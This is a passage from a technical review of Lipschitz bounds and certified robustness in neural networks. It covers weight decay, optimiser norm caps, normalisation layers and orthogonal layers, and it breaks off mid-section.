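Weight decay gives the loss a minimum at finite weights, which cross-entropy alone lacks, because the penalty tends to infinity as the weights grow while cross-entropy can't fall below zero. In the earlier one-dimensional example, f(x) = Wx with one input of each class at −1 and 1, W grew without bound, as log t. With λ = 0.0001 it settles at 7.2, and with λ = 0.01 at 3.4, so a hundredfold increase in decay only about halves the constant.

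For a deep network we can bound the constant at the minimum without knowing anything about the data. Take a ReLU network without biases and with K classes. If all its weights are zero, so are all its logits, each class gets probability 1/K, and the cross-entropy is log K. The penalty is zero, so the penalised loss is log K too. The minimum can't be higher than that. Since cross-entropy is never negative, the penalty at the minimum is at most log K:

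‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖Wₙ‖_F² ≤ 2 · log K / λ.

The left-hand side is ‖θ‖², the sum of all the squared weights. Putting this into the earlier limit on the product bound, (‖θ‖/√n)ⁿ, which treats all layers as equal, gives

‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ ≤ (2 · log K / (nλ))^(n/2).

For ten classes, this gives:

| Decay λ | Limit for 10 layers | Limit for 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 10⁷⁴ |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10⁴⁹ |
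| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 0.1 | 2,071 | 0.13 |

Even with weight decay at λ = 0.01, a hundred times the usual strength, a ten-layer network with a margin of 10 would have a certified radius of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ if its product bound were at the limit.

The limit applies at the minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. But if the penalised loss never rises during training, the same argument holds at every step, with the starting value of the penalised loss in place of log K. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) proves that the penalised loss falls under conditions that include squared-error loss, smooth activation functions and a small enough learning rate. These conditions exclude ReLU, but the result makes it plausible that the limit is relevant to real training runs.

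### How pessimistic the limit is

A network could meet these limits and still have a much smaller constant. The derivation gives away a lot in two places.

A network at the limit would have a penalty of log K, so its penalised loss would be no better than that of a network with all its weights at zero. If training reaches a penalised loss of c, we can replace log K with c in the formula. For ten layers, a penalised loss of 0.23 instead of 2.3 lowers the limit by a factor of 10⁵.

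Second, the Frobenius norm can be much larger than the spectral norm. If a matrix has 100 equal singular values, its Frobenius norm is ten times its spectral norm, and over ten layers that is another factor of 10¹⁰.

Assuming equal layers does not loosen the bound when layers are measured in Frobenius norm. Rescaling can shift size from one layer to another without changing the network's outputs, and the penalty is smallest when the layers have equal Frobenius norms. Weight decay therefore balances the layers, and equal norms give the largest product for a given penalty.

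A case simple enough to solve shows how far apart the limit and the truth can be. Replace f(x) = Wx by a chain of ten factors, f(x) = w₁₀ · … · w₁ · x, with the same two inputs. Its Lipschitz constant is the absolute value of the product, so here the product bound is exact. The weights that minimise the penalised loss give:

| Decay λ | Limit from the formula | Constant at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
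| 0.0001 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 11.1 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁵ | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.11 | 3.2 | 0 |

The formula is useless as an estimate when decay is weak, and it becomes nearly right only when decay is strong enough that the network is close to collapse. Once λ passes about 0.10, setting every weight to zero minimises the regularised loss, and the network no longer classifies. The constant drops straight from about 3 to 0, so in this chain no strength of decay produces a working classifier with a constant of 1.

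Real data sets need more complicated functions than this one, so we shouldn't take 11.1 as typical of a ten-layer image network. With weight decay, the constant may be far below the limit of 10¹⁸, but we can't prove that it is any smaller than this limit from the existence of a minimum alone.

### Why certificates may not improve

The certified radius is 1 in every non-zero row of that last table, as it was for f(x) = Wx throughout training, so weight decay reduced the chain's slope without making it more robust.

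The same is true of each decay step in any bias-free ReLU network. Shrinking every weight in a ten-layer network by 1% multiplies every logit by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and rescaling the logits leaves every certificate unchanged. If decay improves certificates, it does so by affecting how later gradient steps regrow the weights.

Weight decay plausibly helps hold the constant down. The gradient maintains only the parts of the weights that reduce the loss, and decay shrinks the rest. Most of the growth in the product bounds of very deep networks comes from increases in the layers' norms without a matching increase in the logits, and decay should remove this kind of growth.

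Weight decay is an imprecise way to lower the product bound, though, because each step multiplies all of a matrix's singular values by the same number, while the bound depends only on the largest. In a 256 × 256 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 255 of 1, decay takes more from the largest in absolute terms, but the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Decay alone can't halve the largest without halving the other 255, and the gradient must then restore whichever of those the network needs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) give this uniform shrinkage as their reason for designing methods that act only on singular values that are too large.

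The penalty is also a sum over layers, while the bound is a product over them. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, raised this objection to a related penalty on the sum of the spectral norms. For example, ten layers of spectral norm 2 have squared norms that sum to 40 and a product of 1,024. Nine layers of norm 1 and one of norm 5.6 have almost the same sum of squares but a product of only 5.6. If the ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm is the same in every layer, weight decay penalises the two networks almost equally.

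Weight decay resists this growth even less in deeper networks. Increasing each layer's weights by 1.4% doubles the logits of a 50-layer network but raises the penalty by only 2.8%. In a one-layer network, doubling the logits quadruples the penalty.

### Why the optimiser matters

In the argument about the minimum, decay is part of the loss. Many modern optimisers apply it separately. They shrink the weights by the fraction ηλ and then add a rescaled update, so what the decay can guarantee depends on how the update is rescaled.

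Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, gives the clearest guarantee. It keeps a running average of recent gradients and replaces this average with a matrix that has the same singular directions but singular values all close to 1. It then multiplies that matrix by the learning rate η, so the update has a spectral norm of at most η, apart from small errors because Muon computes the replacement approximately.

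Let w be the spectral norm of a weight matrix. Shrinking reduces it to w(1 − λη), and the update can add at most η. The norm can therefore stop growing only where

w = w(1 − λη) + η,

which gives w = 1/λ. If the norm starts below 1/λ it stays below. If it starts above, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − λη, so the excess dies away exponentially, as long as λη is less than 1. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02, it halves about every 350 steps.

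Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove a stronger result in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, the gradient noise and the learning-rate schedule, Muon with decay converges to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the original loss subject to every spectral norm being at most 1/λ. In their experiments with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with λ = 2, all the singular values that began above 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The 1/λ limit also held in larger networks, including a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

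Even when weight decay caps the norm of each matrix, the resulting bound on their product can be too large to be useful. With λ = 0.1, each layer can have a norm of 10, so the product over 50 layers can reach 10⁵⁰. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) proves that decay keeps Muon's weights bounded and uses strengths up to 0.2 in its experiments. At 0.2, each layer can have a norm of 5, and the product over 50 layers can reach about 10³⁵. The bound on the product stops growing with depth only when λ is at least 1.

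The cap can be looser for convolutions, because Muon implementations usually flatten the filters into a matrix and cap the norm of that matrix. With a 3 × 3 filter, each input value appears in up to nine overlapping patches, so the convolution can stretch its input by up to three times the flattened matrix's norm. A cap of 0.5 then allows a factor of 1.5 per layer, and the product across layers can grow again. Gouk and colleagues compared the norm of the convolution with that of the flattened matrix for randomly chosen single filters and found them very different every time.

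Actual norms can be much lower than the cap of 1/λ, which a matrix's norm reaches only if its updates keep pushing in the same direction. If the updates were unrelated, a typical singular value would settle near √(η/(2λ)). For a learning rate η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.3, compared with a cap of 10. Real updates fall in between, because successive gradients are partly correlated and Muon averages them.

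Weight decay also differs from a hard limit because it shrinks weights that are already well within that limit. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) points out that this shrinkage can pull a network away from a stationary point of the loss, whereas an explicit constraint would leave it there.

Changing the decay schedule changes the cap. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes a version of Muon that reduces the decay in proportion to the learning rate as training goes on. Putting this into the equilibrium equation gives a cap of 1/λ times the ratio of the peak learning rate to the current one. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, the cap is ten times higher, but the steps are so small that the weights may not have time to reach it.

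### What AdamW and SGD guarantee

AdamW, the version of Adam that applies decay separately, does not cap the spectral norm at 1/λ. It rescales each weight's update individually, so its natural limit is on individual weights. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW uses the whole data set at every step and converges, it converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to no weight exceeding 1/λ in absolute value. The theorem assumes that the learning rate never rises, that its sum over training is infinite, and that Adam's two averaging rates satisfy a further condition.

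A limit on single weights only loosely limits the spectral norm of a large matrix. A d × d matrix whose entries all equal 1/λ stretches the vector (1, 1, …, 1) by a factor of d/λ. With λ = 0.1 and a width of 256, that factor is 2,560, compared with 10 under Muon. Over 50 such layers, the product of the factors could reach 10¹⁷⁰.

The size of an SGD update depends on the gradient, but Xie and Li show that the equilibrium argument works in any norm in which the updates are bounded. If no gradient is longer than B, the cap on each layer's weight norm is B/λ, which is 10,000 for gradients clipped to length 1 and a decay of 0.0001. Decay strengths therefore aren't comparable across optimisers. A decay of 0.1 is ordinary for AdamW but would be enormous for SGD on an image network.

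### What happened in trained networks

In the most direct test of how decay strength affects measured steepness, Khromov and Singh trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs at each of eight strengths, from zero to 0.0025. The sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell, with some noise, as the decay increased. So stronger decay made the network flatter at its training images, which the product bound alone could not have shown.

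The result is weaker evidence for the mechanism described above than it looks, because this network has batch normalisation, which makes weight decay work differently. It also doesn't account for the margins, which may have shrunk just as much. The effect isn't specific to weight decay either, since the lower bound also fell with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

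Newhouse and colleagues compared optimisers in about 1,600 small ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with three layers, 256 hidden units per layer, and no biases or normalisation. They tested several ways of limiting the weights, including ordinary weight decay at ten strengths (0.01 to 1 for AdamW, 0.001 to 1 for Muon) and many learning rates. With weight decay alone, Muon reached a lower validation loss at a lower product bound than AdamW did. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that Muon's cap of 1/λ may be the reason. That fits the theory, but the sweep doesn't separate the effect of the cap from that of other differences between the optimisers.

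Two networks that both classified about 45% of test images correctly had product bounds that differed by a factor of about 500. The bound was 7,618.8 for the network trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1, and 15.2 for the other.

These figures use the root-mean-square norm, which divides a vector's Euclidean length by the square root of its number of entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the output has 10, so we multiply by √(10/3072), or 0.057, to get Euclidean bounds of about 435 for the AdamW network and 0.87 for the other. At a margin of 1, the certified radii would be 0.0016 and 0.82, in whatever units the networks received their inputs. The AdamW network was more confident and probably had larger margins, but they would need to be 500 times larger than the other network's to give the same certified radius.

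Newhouse and colleagues attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with changes of increasing Euclidean size. As the changes grew, the network with the small bound kept a higher accuracy, and its average probability for the correct class declined slowly. The AdamW network's average probability started higher but dropped sharply.

The robust network was trained using Muon without weight decay, and a separate method held each matrix's norm to at most 3, so weight decay can't explain its lower bound. Comparing the two networks shows that AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 produced a bound hundreds of times larger than was needed for 45% accuracy.

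### What stronger decay costs

A controlled test of weight decay would train one architecture without normalisation at many decay strengths and report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for each, but the closest experiments measure other things.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) comes closest to linking weight decay to robustness. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions in which it is linear, and local complexity measures how densely these regions are packed around the data. In several networks, local complexity fell late in training while robustness to attacks improved. In a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on part of MNIST with Adam, it seemed to fall earlier when weight decay was stronger. However, both findings are correlations, and they come from different runs.

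Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, studied the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature with respect to the weights. In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a decay of 0.02 held the sharpness at about 80, where the standard theory predicts about 100. Raising the decay into the range where this happens did not harm the test loss, so a decay 200 times the usual 0.0001 can be harmless in a small network trained by gradient descent on the full data set. But sharpness measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, and a network with low sharpness can still be easy to attack through its inputs.

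In the sweep by Newhouse and colleagues, the most accurate Muon network restrained by decay alone had λ = 0.1. Stronger decay, up to λ = 1, did not improve accuracy further. At λ = 0.1, decay permits a norm of 10 per layer, in their rescaled norm, which is tolerable in a three-layer network. Methods that limit the spectral norms directly came within one percentage point of that network's accuracy with a lower product bound. Much of the bound's size under decay therefore did not contribute to accuracy.

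## Do normalisation layers shrink the constant or make it explode?

Normalisation layers can either shrink the Lipschitz constant or make it explode. Each one divides by a standard deviation, so it damps changes when that standard deviation is above 1 and amplifies them when it is below 1. In trained image networks the standard deviations are often large, mostly because the weights before them have grown. Dividing by them cancels part of that growth, but the resulting bound is still vacuous. Normalisation can also make an otherwise harmless network exponentially steep by amplifying directions in which the training data hardly vary.

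### What the layers compute

After training, batch normalisation turns each feature x into

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant. No feature affects any other, so the Jacobian is diagonal, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is max|γ/σ| when ε is negligible.

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others. Suppose a batch contains two images, and a feature is 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.05, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the outputs are −1 and 1. If the second value drops to 0.4, the first image's output jumps from −1 to 1, although the first image hasn't changed.

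In a batch of m images, the effect of image j's value on image i's output is

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = γ/√(σ² + ε) · (δᵢⱼ − 1/m − zᵢzⱼ/m),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and z is the normalised value before scaling and shifting. The last two terms arise because xⱼ also changes the batch's mean and variance. They shrink as the batch grows.

Layer normalisation applies the same calculation to the n features of one example. Than writes its Jacobian, without the learned scale, as 1/√(σ² + ε) times two matrices that cannot stretch any vector. One removes the mean, and the other shrinks the component along the centred activations. The spectral norm is therefore at most 1/√(σ² + ε). With three or more features it equals this bound, because some direction passes through both matrices unchanged.

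The worst case is an example whose features are all equal. Then σ is 0 and the factor is 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵.

### A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude

Than extends the product bound to networks with normalisation by multiplying it by the Lipschitz constants of the normalisation layers. If each of 20 such layers has a constant of 0.1, the bound is 10²⁰ times smaller than the product of the weight norms alone. The bound shrinks exponentially as normalisation layers are added, but because this compares two upper bounds, it doesn't show that the true constant falls by the same factor.

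The reduction requires large standard deviations, so Than recorded the variances of the activations while training on CIFAR-10. The variances started small, then rose rapidly in several layers, often far above 1. In some layers they kept rising after the training error was close to zero. For ResNet18, the product of 1/σ over its 20 batch normalisation layers was about 10⁻²⁵, the same as if σ were about 18 in every layer.

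The product of that network's weight norms was about 10⁵⁰, so multiplying the two gives 10²⁵. Normalisation halves the exponent, but the certificate is still useless, because at a margin of 10 the certified radius would be 7 × 10⁻²⁵.

The 10²⁵ figure is also not a proven bound for this ResNet18. The analysis leaves out the learned scales γ and the network's shortcuts. Than also doesn't explain how the channels of a layer, up to 512 of them, are combined into one σ. A valid bound has to use the channel with the largest |γ/σ|. If every γ is 1, and one channel has a σ of 0.1 while the rest have a σ of 10, the layer can amplify a change tenfold even though it damps changes in all the other channels.

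Other parts of the calculation make the bound too large. Than's lemma gives the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation as the length of a vector with an entry of 1/√(σ² + ε) for each feature. The proof correctly finds that the Jacobian is diagonal, but the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, not the length of that vector. For 512 features that all have a σ of 10, the true constant is 0.1 and the lemma gives 2.3. Over 20 layers, this turns a reduction by a factor of 10²⁰ into growth by a factor of about 10⁷.

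The theorem still holds despite the mistake, because the length of a vector is never smaller than its largest entry, and correcting the mistake gives a tighter bound. With the right norm, and without γ, a layer reduces the bound whenever every σ is above 1. In the lemma's version, a layer with 512 equal values of σ reduces it only if they exceed 22.6, so the average of 18 measured in ResNet18 would not be enough in the widest layers. The bound for group normalisation, which applies layer normalisation to separate groups of features, is also looser than necessary because it adds the groups' constants together. The largest constant is enough, since the groups don't interact.

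Bounding the weights and the normalisation separately can also loosen the bound. Suppose a layer has the weight matrix diag(10, 0.1), and its two output features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The weight norm is 10 and the largest 1/σ is 10, so the product is 100. But the normalisation undoes the weights, so together they have a Lipschitz constant of 1. After training, a certifier can avoid this source of looseness by multiplying the two matrices before taking the norm.

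For layer normalisation, the theorem gives no reduction over unrestricted inputs. It uses the smallest σ that any input can produce, which is √ε when ε is included. Each layer contributes a factor of 316 when ε = 10⁻⁵. The constant can shrink only if we restrict the inputs to those that keep σ large in every layer.

### Why the size of the weights doesn't matter

If we multiply the weights before a batch normalisation layer by 10, the layer's inputs and their standard deviation both become ten times larger. The layer divides by the standard deviation, so its outputs stay the same. This scale invariance is exact when ε is zero and very nearly exact when σ² is much larger than ε.

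Much of the reduction that Than measured therefore does not make the network smoother. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten raises the weight product tenfold and lowers that layer's 1/σ tenfold, so the network computes the same function. We could rescale a normalised network's weights until their product was 1 or 10¹⁰⁰ without changing any predictions. Rescaling does not change ‖W‖/σ, which compares the most that a layer can stretch any vector with the spread of the layer's outputs on the data.

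That ratio can be well above 1 even before training. In a wide layer with as many inputs as outputs, independent random weights, and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, each output's standard deviation equals the length of its row of weights. The weight matrix's spectral norm is about twice that length, so the ratio is about 2.

If a normalised feature follows a standard normal distribution, ReLU reduces its variance to 0.34. The next layer's σ then falls to 0.58 times the length of a row, and the ratio rises to 3.4. Fifty such layers give a bound of about 10²⁷, which is what Khromov and Singh computed for ResNet50 before training. The close agreement is partly luck, because this calculation ignores shortcuts and treats convolutions as ordinary matrices.

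### How normalisation can cause an explosion

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari et al.) proves that a normalised network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activations are linear. Without normalisation, the product bound would limit such a network's constant to 1. The paper also proves that sensitivity to the weights can grow exponentially.

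Limiting the norms of the weight matrices doesn't help because of scale invariance. If a network normalises after every weight matrix, we can divide each matrix by its norm to meet the limit without changing the network's function, so the limit rules out almost no functions.

A small example shows how the growth can arise when batch normalisation uses stored statistics, as it does after training. Each layer has two features. In the training data the two input features are always equal, so every training input has the form (z, z), where z is taken to have a standard deviation of 1. Every layer applies the weight matrix with rows (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75), followed by batch normalisation with γ = 1 and no activation function.

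This matrix halves the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. On the training data, both output features have a standard deviation of 0.5, so batch normalisation doubles them. This restores the data to their original values, but it also doubles any change in the direction (1, −1), which the matrix had not shrunk.

After 50 layers, such a change has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Without the normalisation layers, the Lipschitz constant is 1. We can't detect the problem from the training data, because no training input has any component in the direction that grows.

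The growth stops if the data vary even slightly in that direction. Suppose each input also contains a small multiple of (1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.001. Each layer doubles this variation. After about ten layers it is as large as the rest of the data, so it raises σ and the amplification fades. The constant levels off at about 1,000.

For linear activations, this limits L. Each of the n final normalised features has variance 1 when γ = 1, so their total variance is n. If the data's variance is at least λ in every input direction, the direction that the network stretches by L contributes at least L² · λ to that total. So L can be at most √(n/λ), however deep the network is. For photographs, λ is likely to be tiny and the limit therefore large, because fine pixel-level patterns vary little from one image to another. The argument does not hold for ReLU.

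Layer normalisation can make the constant explode in the same way. In a stack of ten such layers with identity matrices between them, every layer has σ = 0 at an all-zero input and multiplies small changes by 316, apart from changes to the mean, so the network's constant is 316¹⁰, or 10²⁵. Yet the outputs can never be far apart, because layer normalisation limits their length to √n. The network is this steep only in a tiny region that an ordinary image may never come near, but a global bound has to include it. Batch normalisation in training mode behaves the same way at a batch of identical images.

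### Do the two results conflict?

Than's theorem and the result of Soleymani and colleagues are compatible because they concern different values of σ. Than considers networks with large weights and large standard deviations, where dividing by σ lowers the bound. When every weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, the standard deviations are often below 1, and dividing by them raises the bound. In the two-feature example, the bound with the correct norm is (1 × 2)⁵⁰, which equals the network's constant. The extended product bound covers both cases and can be large in both.

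The example also suggests which changes to an image should do the most damage. Its training data fill only one direction, and the harmful change adds a second. Soleymani and colleagues' theory similarly implies that changes that raise the rank of the input matrix (its number of independent directions) should grow much more than changes of equal size within the directions already present.

They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Changes that created new directions reduced accuracy, confidence and margins substantially more than other changes did. This supports the prediction with results from real classifiers rather than a comparison of bounds. It is weaker evidence that normalisation is the cause, because any network may respond badly to directions missing from its training data. The decisive comparison is with the same architecture without normalisation.

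Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested the effect of normalisation more directly and found that batch normalisation lowered robustness to small input changes by double-digit percentages on five data sets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that normalisation makes networks smoother in the way that matters for certificates, though it doesn't show which mechanism caused the drop.

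### Exploding gradients before training

The inventors of batch normalisation conjectured that it might keep the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1. Greg Yang of Microsoft Research disproved this for randomly initialised networks in *Batch Normalization Causes Gradient Explosion in Deep Randomly Initialized Networks*, showing that batch normalisation makes their gradients grow exponentially with depth. The gradient for the first layer's weights passes through the Jacobians of all the later layers, so this growth means the network is also steep with respect to its early activations.

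We can estimate the rate for ReLU by following a small change through one layer when the batch is large. Batch normalisation gives each feature a variance of 1. ReLU then switches off about half the units, which halves the squared length of a typical change, but it reduces the features' variance further, to 0.34. Random weights with rows of length 1 preserve both quantities on average. The next normalisation layer restores the variance to 1, which multiplies the squared length of the change by 1/0.34.

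Each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of a typical change by 0.5/0.34, or 1.47, and its length by 1.21. Over 50 layers, the change grows about 14,000-fold. This is real sensitivity in a typical direction, unlike the product bound's factor of 3.4 per layer.

The explosion may not last. *The Disharmony between BN and ReLU Causes Gradient Explosion* (Paik and Choi, 2023) attributes instability early in training to an explosion of this kind, and finds that correlation between activations stops it from persisting. This fits the calculation above, which assumes uncorrelated features. When features rise and fall together, their weighted sum can have a larger standard deviation, so normalisation amplifies it less.

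Shortcuts also slow the growth. Labatie (2018) shows that in randomly initialised residual networks with batch normalisation, the growth follows a power law in depth instead of an exponential. Each block adds its output to the shortcut, so after l blocks the variance of the activations is roughly proportional to l. The next block's normalisation divides by a standard deviation of about √l, so each later block contributes less. If block l multiplies the squared length of a change by 1 + a/l, the total grows roughly as l to the power a. With a = 1.5 and 50 blocks, the length of a typical change grows less than 20-fold.

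### A normalised network without the explosion

*Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network whose gradients stay bounded at any depth. Its weight matrices are random and orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and its activations are linear. The batch contains as many examples as each layer has features. Batch normalisation runs in training mode and divides each feature by the length of the vector of its values across the batch, without subtracting the mean.

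The proof tracks how close the examples in a batch are to being orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Meterez and colleagues measure this with the isometry gap, which is zero for orthogonal examples of equal length and infinite for linearly dependent ones. On average, the gap shrinks exponentially with depth. Orthogonal weights don't change the length of the gradient, so only the normalisation layers can make it grow, and the isometry gap limits the factor by which each layer can lengthen it. Because the gap shrinks exponentially, the logarithms of these factors have a finite sum.

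The guarantee does not cover linearly dependent batches. If a batch contains the same photograph twice, the two copies remain identical in every layer. But if we alter one copy even slightly, so that the examples become linearly independent, a deep enough network makes all of them nearly orthogonal. A tiny change in the input therefore produces a large change in the output. When Meterez and colleagues repeated CIFAR-10 images within a batch, the gradients exploded with depth. They did not explode for linearly independent batches, which include most random batches from the standard data sets.

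The danger from repeated images arises only in training mode, where the images in a batch share normalisation statistics. A deployed classifier with stored statistics processes each image separately, so an attacker who alters one image cannot exploit this effect. The two-feature example uses stored statistics, so it still applies to such a classifier.

The theorem's bound doesn't grow with depth, but it can still be enormous. It limits the expected logarithm of the gradient norm to a constant times d⁵ · (φ³ + 1), where d is the width and φ is the initial isometry gap. For a width of 100, d⁵ is 10¹⁰, so the bound allows gradients of the order of e to the power 10¹⁰. The measured gradients were far smaller than this, although they grew exponentially with depth when the weights were Gaussian and levelled off only when the weights were orthogonal.

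Nonlinear activations bring the explosion back because they push the examples away from orthogonality. Meterez and colleagues countered this by multiplying each activation function's input by a gain that moves towards zero in successive layers, which makes tanh and sine increasingly linear. Gradients then stayed bounded in very deep networks, and training accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended little on depth. They showed that normalisation doesn't have to cause exploding gradients, but only for networks very different from ordinary image classifiers.

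### Smoother in the weights, not in the inputs

Batch normalisation also has a reputation for making networks smoother. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained VGG, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with and without it. At various points in training, they moved the weights along the gradient and measured how the loss and its gradient changed. Without batch normalisation, the loss varied much more along this path, and the gradient changed up to nearly 100 times as much, especially early in training. Other ways of normalising the activations had a similar smoothing effect.

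These results concern sensitivity to changes in the weights, while certificates concern sensitivity to changes in the input. Scale invariance shows that the first implies little about the second. If we multiply the weights before a normalisation layer by 10, the gradient with respect to those weights becomes ten times smaller, because a step of the same length is now a smaller relative change. But the network's output is the same for every input, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to the input doesn't change.

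Yang concludes the opposite, that batch normalisation "roughens" the loss at initialisation. The two findings probably differ because of depth and timing. VGG has fewer than 20 layers, so growth by a factor of 1.21 per layer compounds to a factor of less than 40. Santurkar and colleagues also measured the loss throughout training, and the initial explosion may have faded as training went on.

### What weight decay does in a normalised network

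When normalisation follows a layer, weight decay cannot directly lower their combined Lipschitz constant, because shrinking the layer's weights doesn't change the normalised outputs. Weight decay does affect how fast the weights change direction during training. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, describe batch normalisation as separating the length of the weights from their direction, and only the direction affects the function the network computes.

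Let w be the vector of weights feeding one normalised feature. Rescaling w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, a step of plain SGD with learning rate η and gradient g changes the squared length of w from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖², so without weight decay w can only get longer.

The gradient is also inversely proportional to the length, so we can write ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖, where G depends only on the direction. One step turns the weights by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖, which equals G · η/‖w‖². The ratio η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. It falls as the weights grow, so training slows down even if η stays the same.

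Weight decay of strength λ counteracts this by removing about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared length at each step. The length stops changing when this equals the amount that the gradient adds, η²G²/‖w‖². At that point, each step turns the weights by an angle of

√(2ηλ),

and G has cancelled out. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the angle is 0.0045 radians, or about a quarter of a degree. A tenfold increase in decay turns the weights about three times as far per step. Decay here acts as a control on the learning rate.

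The same mechanism can even out differences between layers. When a layer's gradients explode, the norm of its weights grows quickly, which lowers its effective learning rate. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* proves that, for any constant learning rate, the effective rates of different layers converge to the same value despite the initial explosion. But if weight decay shrinks the weights too far, the gradients become very large and the effective learning rate rises sharply. *Weight-norm criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) attributes sudden spikes in the training loss to this combination of normalisation and weight decay.

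Decay does directly affect the last layer, because no normalisation follows it. Shrinking that layer's weights lowers the Lipschitz constant and the margins by nearly the same factor, so certificates hardly change. Developers often apply decay to the learned scales and shifts as well. In a plain ReLU network, the next normalisation layer cancels a uniform reduction in them, but in a residual network the reduction can change how much each block contributes relative to its shortcut.

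This leaves two explanations for Khromov and Singh's finding that stronger decay lowered the sampled lower bound in a 20-layer residual network with batch normalisation. Decay may have shrunk the last layer's weights, and the logits with them. Or the higher effective learning rate may have led training to a smoother function. Measuring the ratio of the Jacobian norm to the margin would distinguish between them, because shrinking the last layer's weights does not change that ratio.

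## Can networks be trained to have useful certificates?

Networks can be trained to have useful certificates, but so far only at small radii and, on ImageNet, with a large loss of accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best deterministic results, certifying 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and 41.2% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Methods of this kind hold the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1, so the product bound is 1 at any depth, and train the network to have large margins.

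### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation replaces each weight matrix W by W/‖W‖, which has norm 1. The division is part of the network, so gradient descent can change W freely without breaking this constraint. Programs use power iteration to find ‖W‖ with little compute. They repeatedly multiply a vector by W and then by Wᵀ and rescale it, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most.

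Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value shrinks every singular value by the same factor. If a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, they become 1 and 0.1. If ten such layers in a row each multiply a change by 0.1, it ends up 10¹⁰ times smaller. The Lipschitz bound of 1 is valid, but the logits hardly respond to that change, so the network can't use it to build a margin.

Capping the singular values at 1 does less damage because it lowers only those above 1, so 10 and 1 become 1 and 1. Values that are already small stay small, though, so they still shrink both the signals passing forward and the gradients passing back. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies Lipschitz constraints to object detection, therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1.

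### Why orthogonal layers make the product bound tight

A square matrix whose singular values are all 1 is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. The product bound is loose mainly because the direction one layer stretches most can fail to line up with the direction the next layer stretches most. An orthogonal matrix stretches no direction more than any other, which removes this source of looseness.

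If every hidden layer is orthogonal and the activation function only reorders its inputs or flips their signs, then at almost every input the network's Jacobian is Wₙ times a product of orthogonal matrices. That product is orthogonal, so multiplying Wₙ by it leaves the singular values of Wₙ unchanged. The Jacobian norm is therefore ‖Wₙ‖, which is also the product bound. In practice, some layers have fewer outputs than inputs. These layers discard some directions, as Luo and colleagues note, so the bound can be slightly loose.

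Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. For example, the function |x| + 1 has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0, and it is always positive, so it has no decision boundary. The certified radius at x = 3 is still only 4.

An ordinary gradient step would make the matrix non-orthogonal, so training needs a way to restore or maintain the property. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, describe three approaches:

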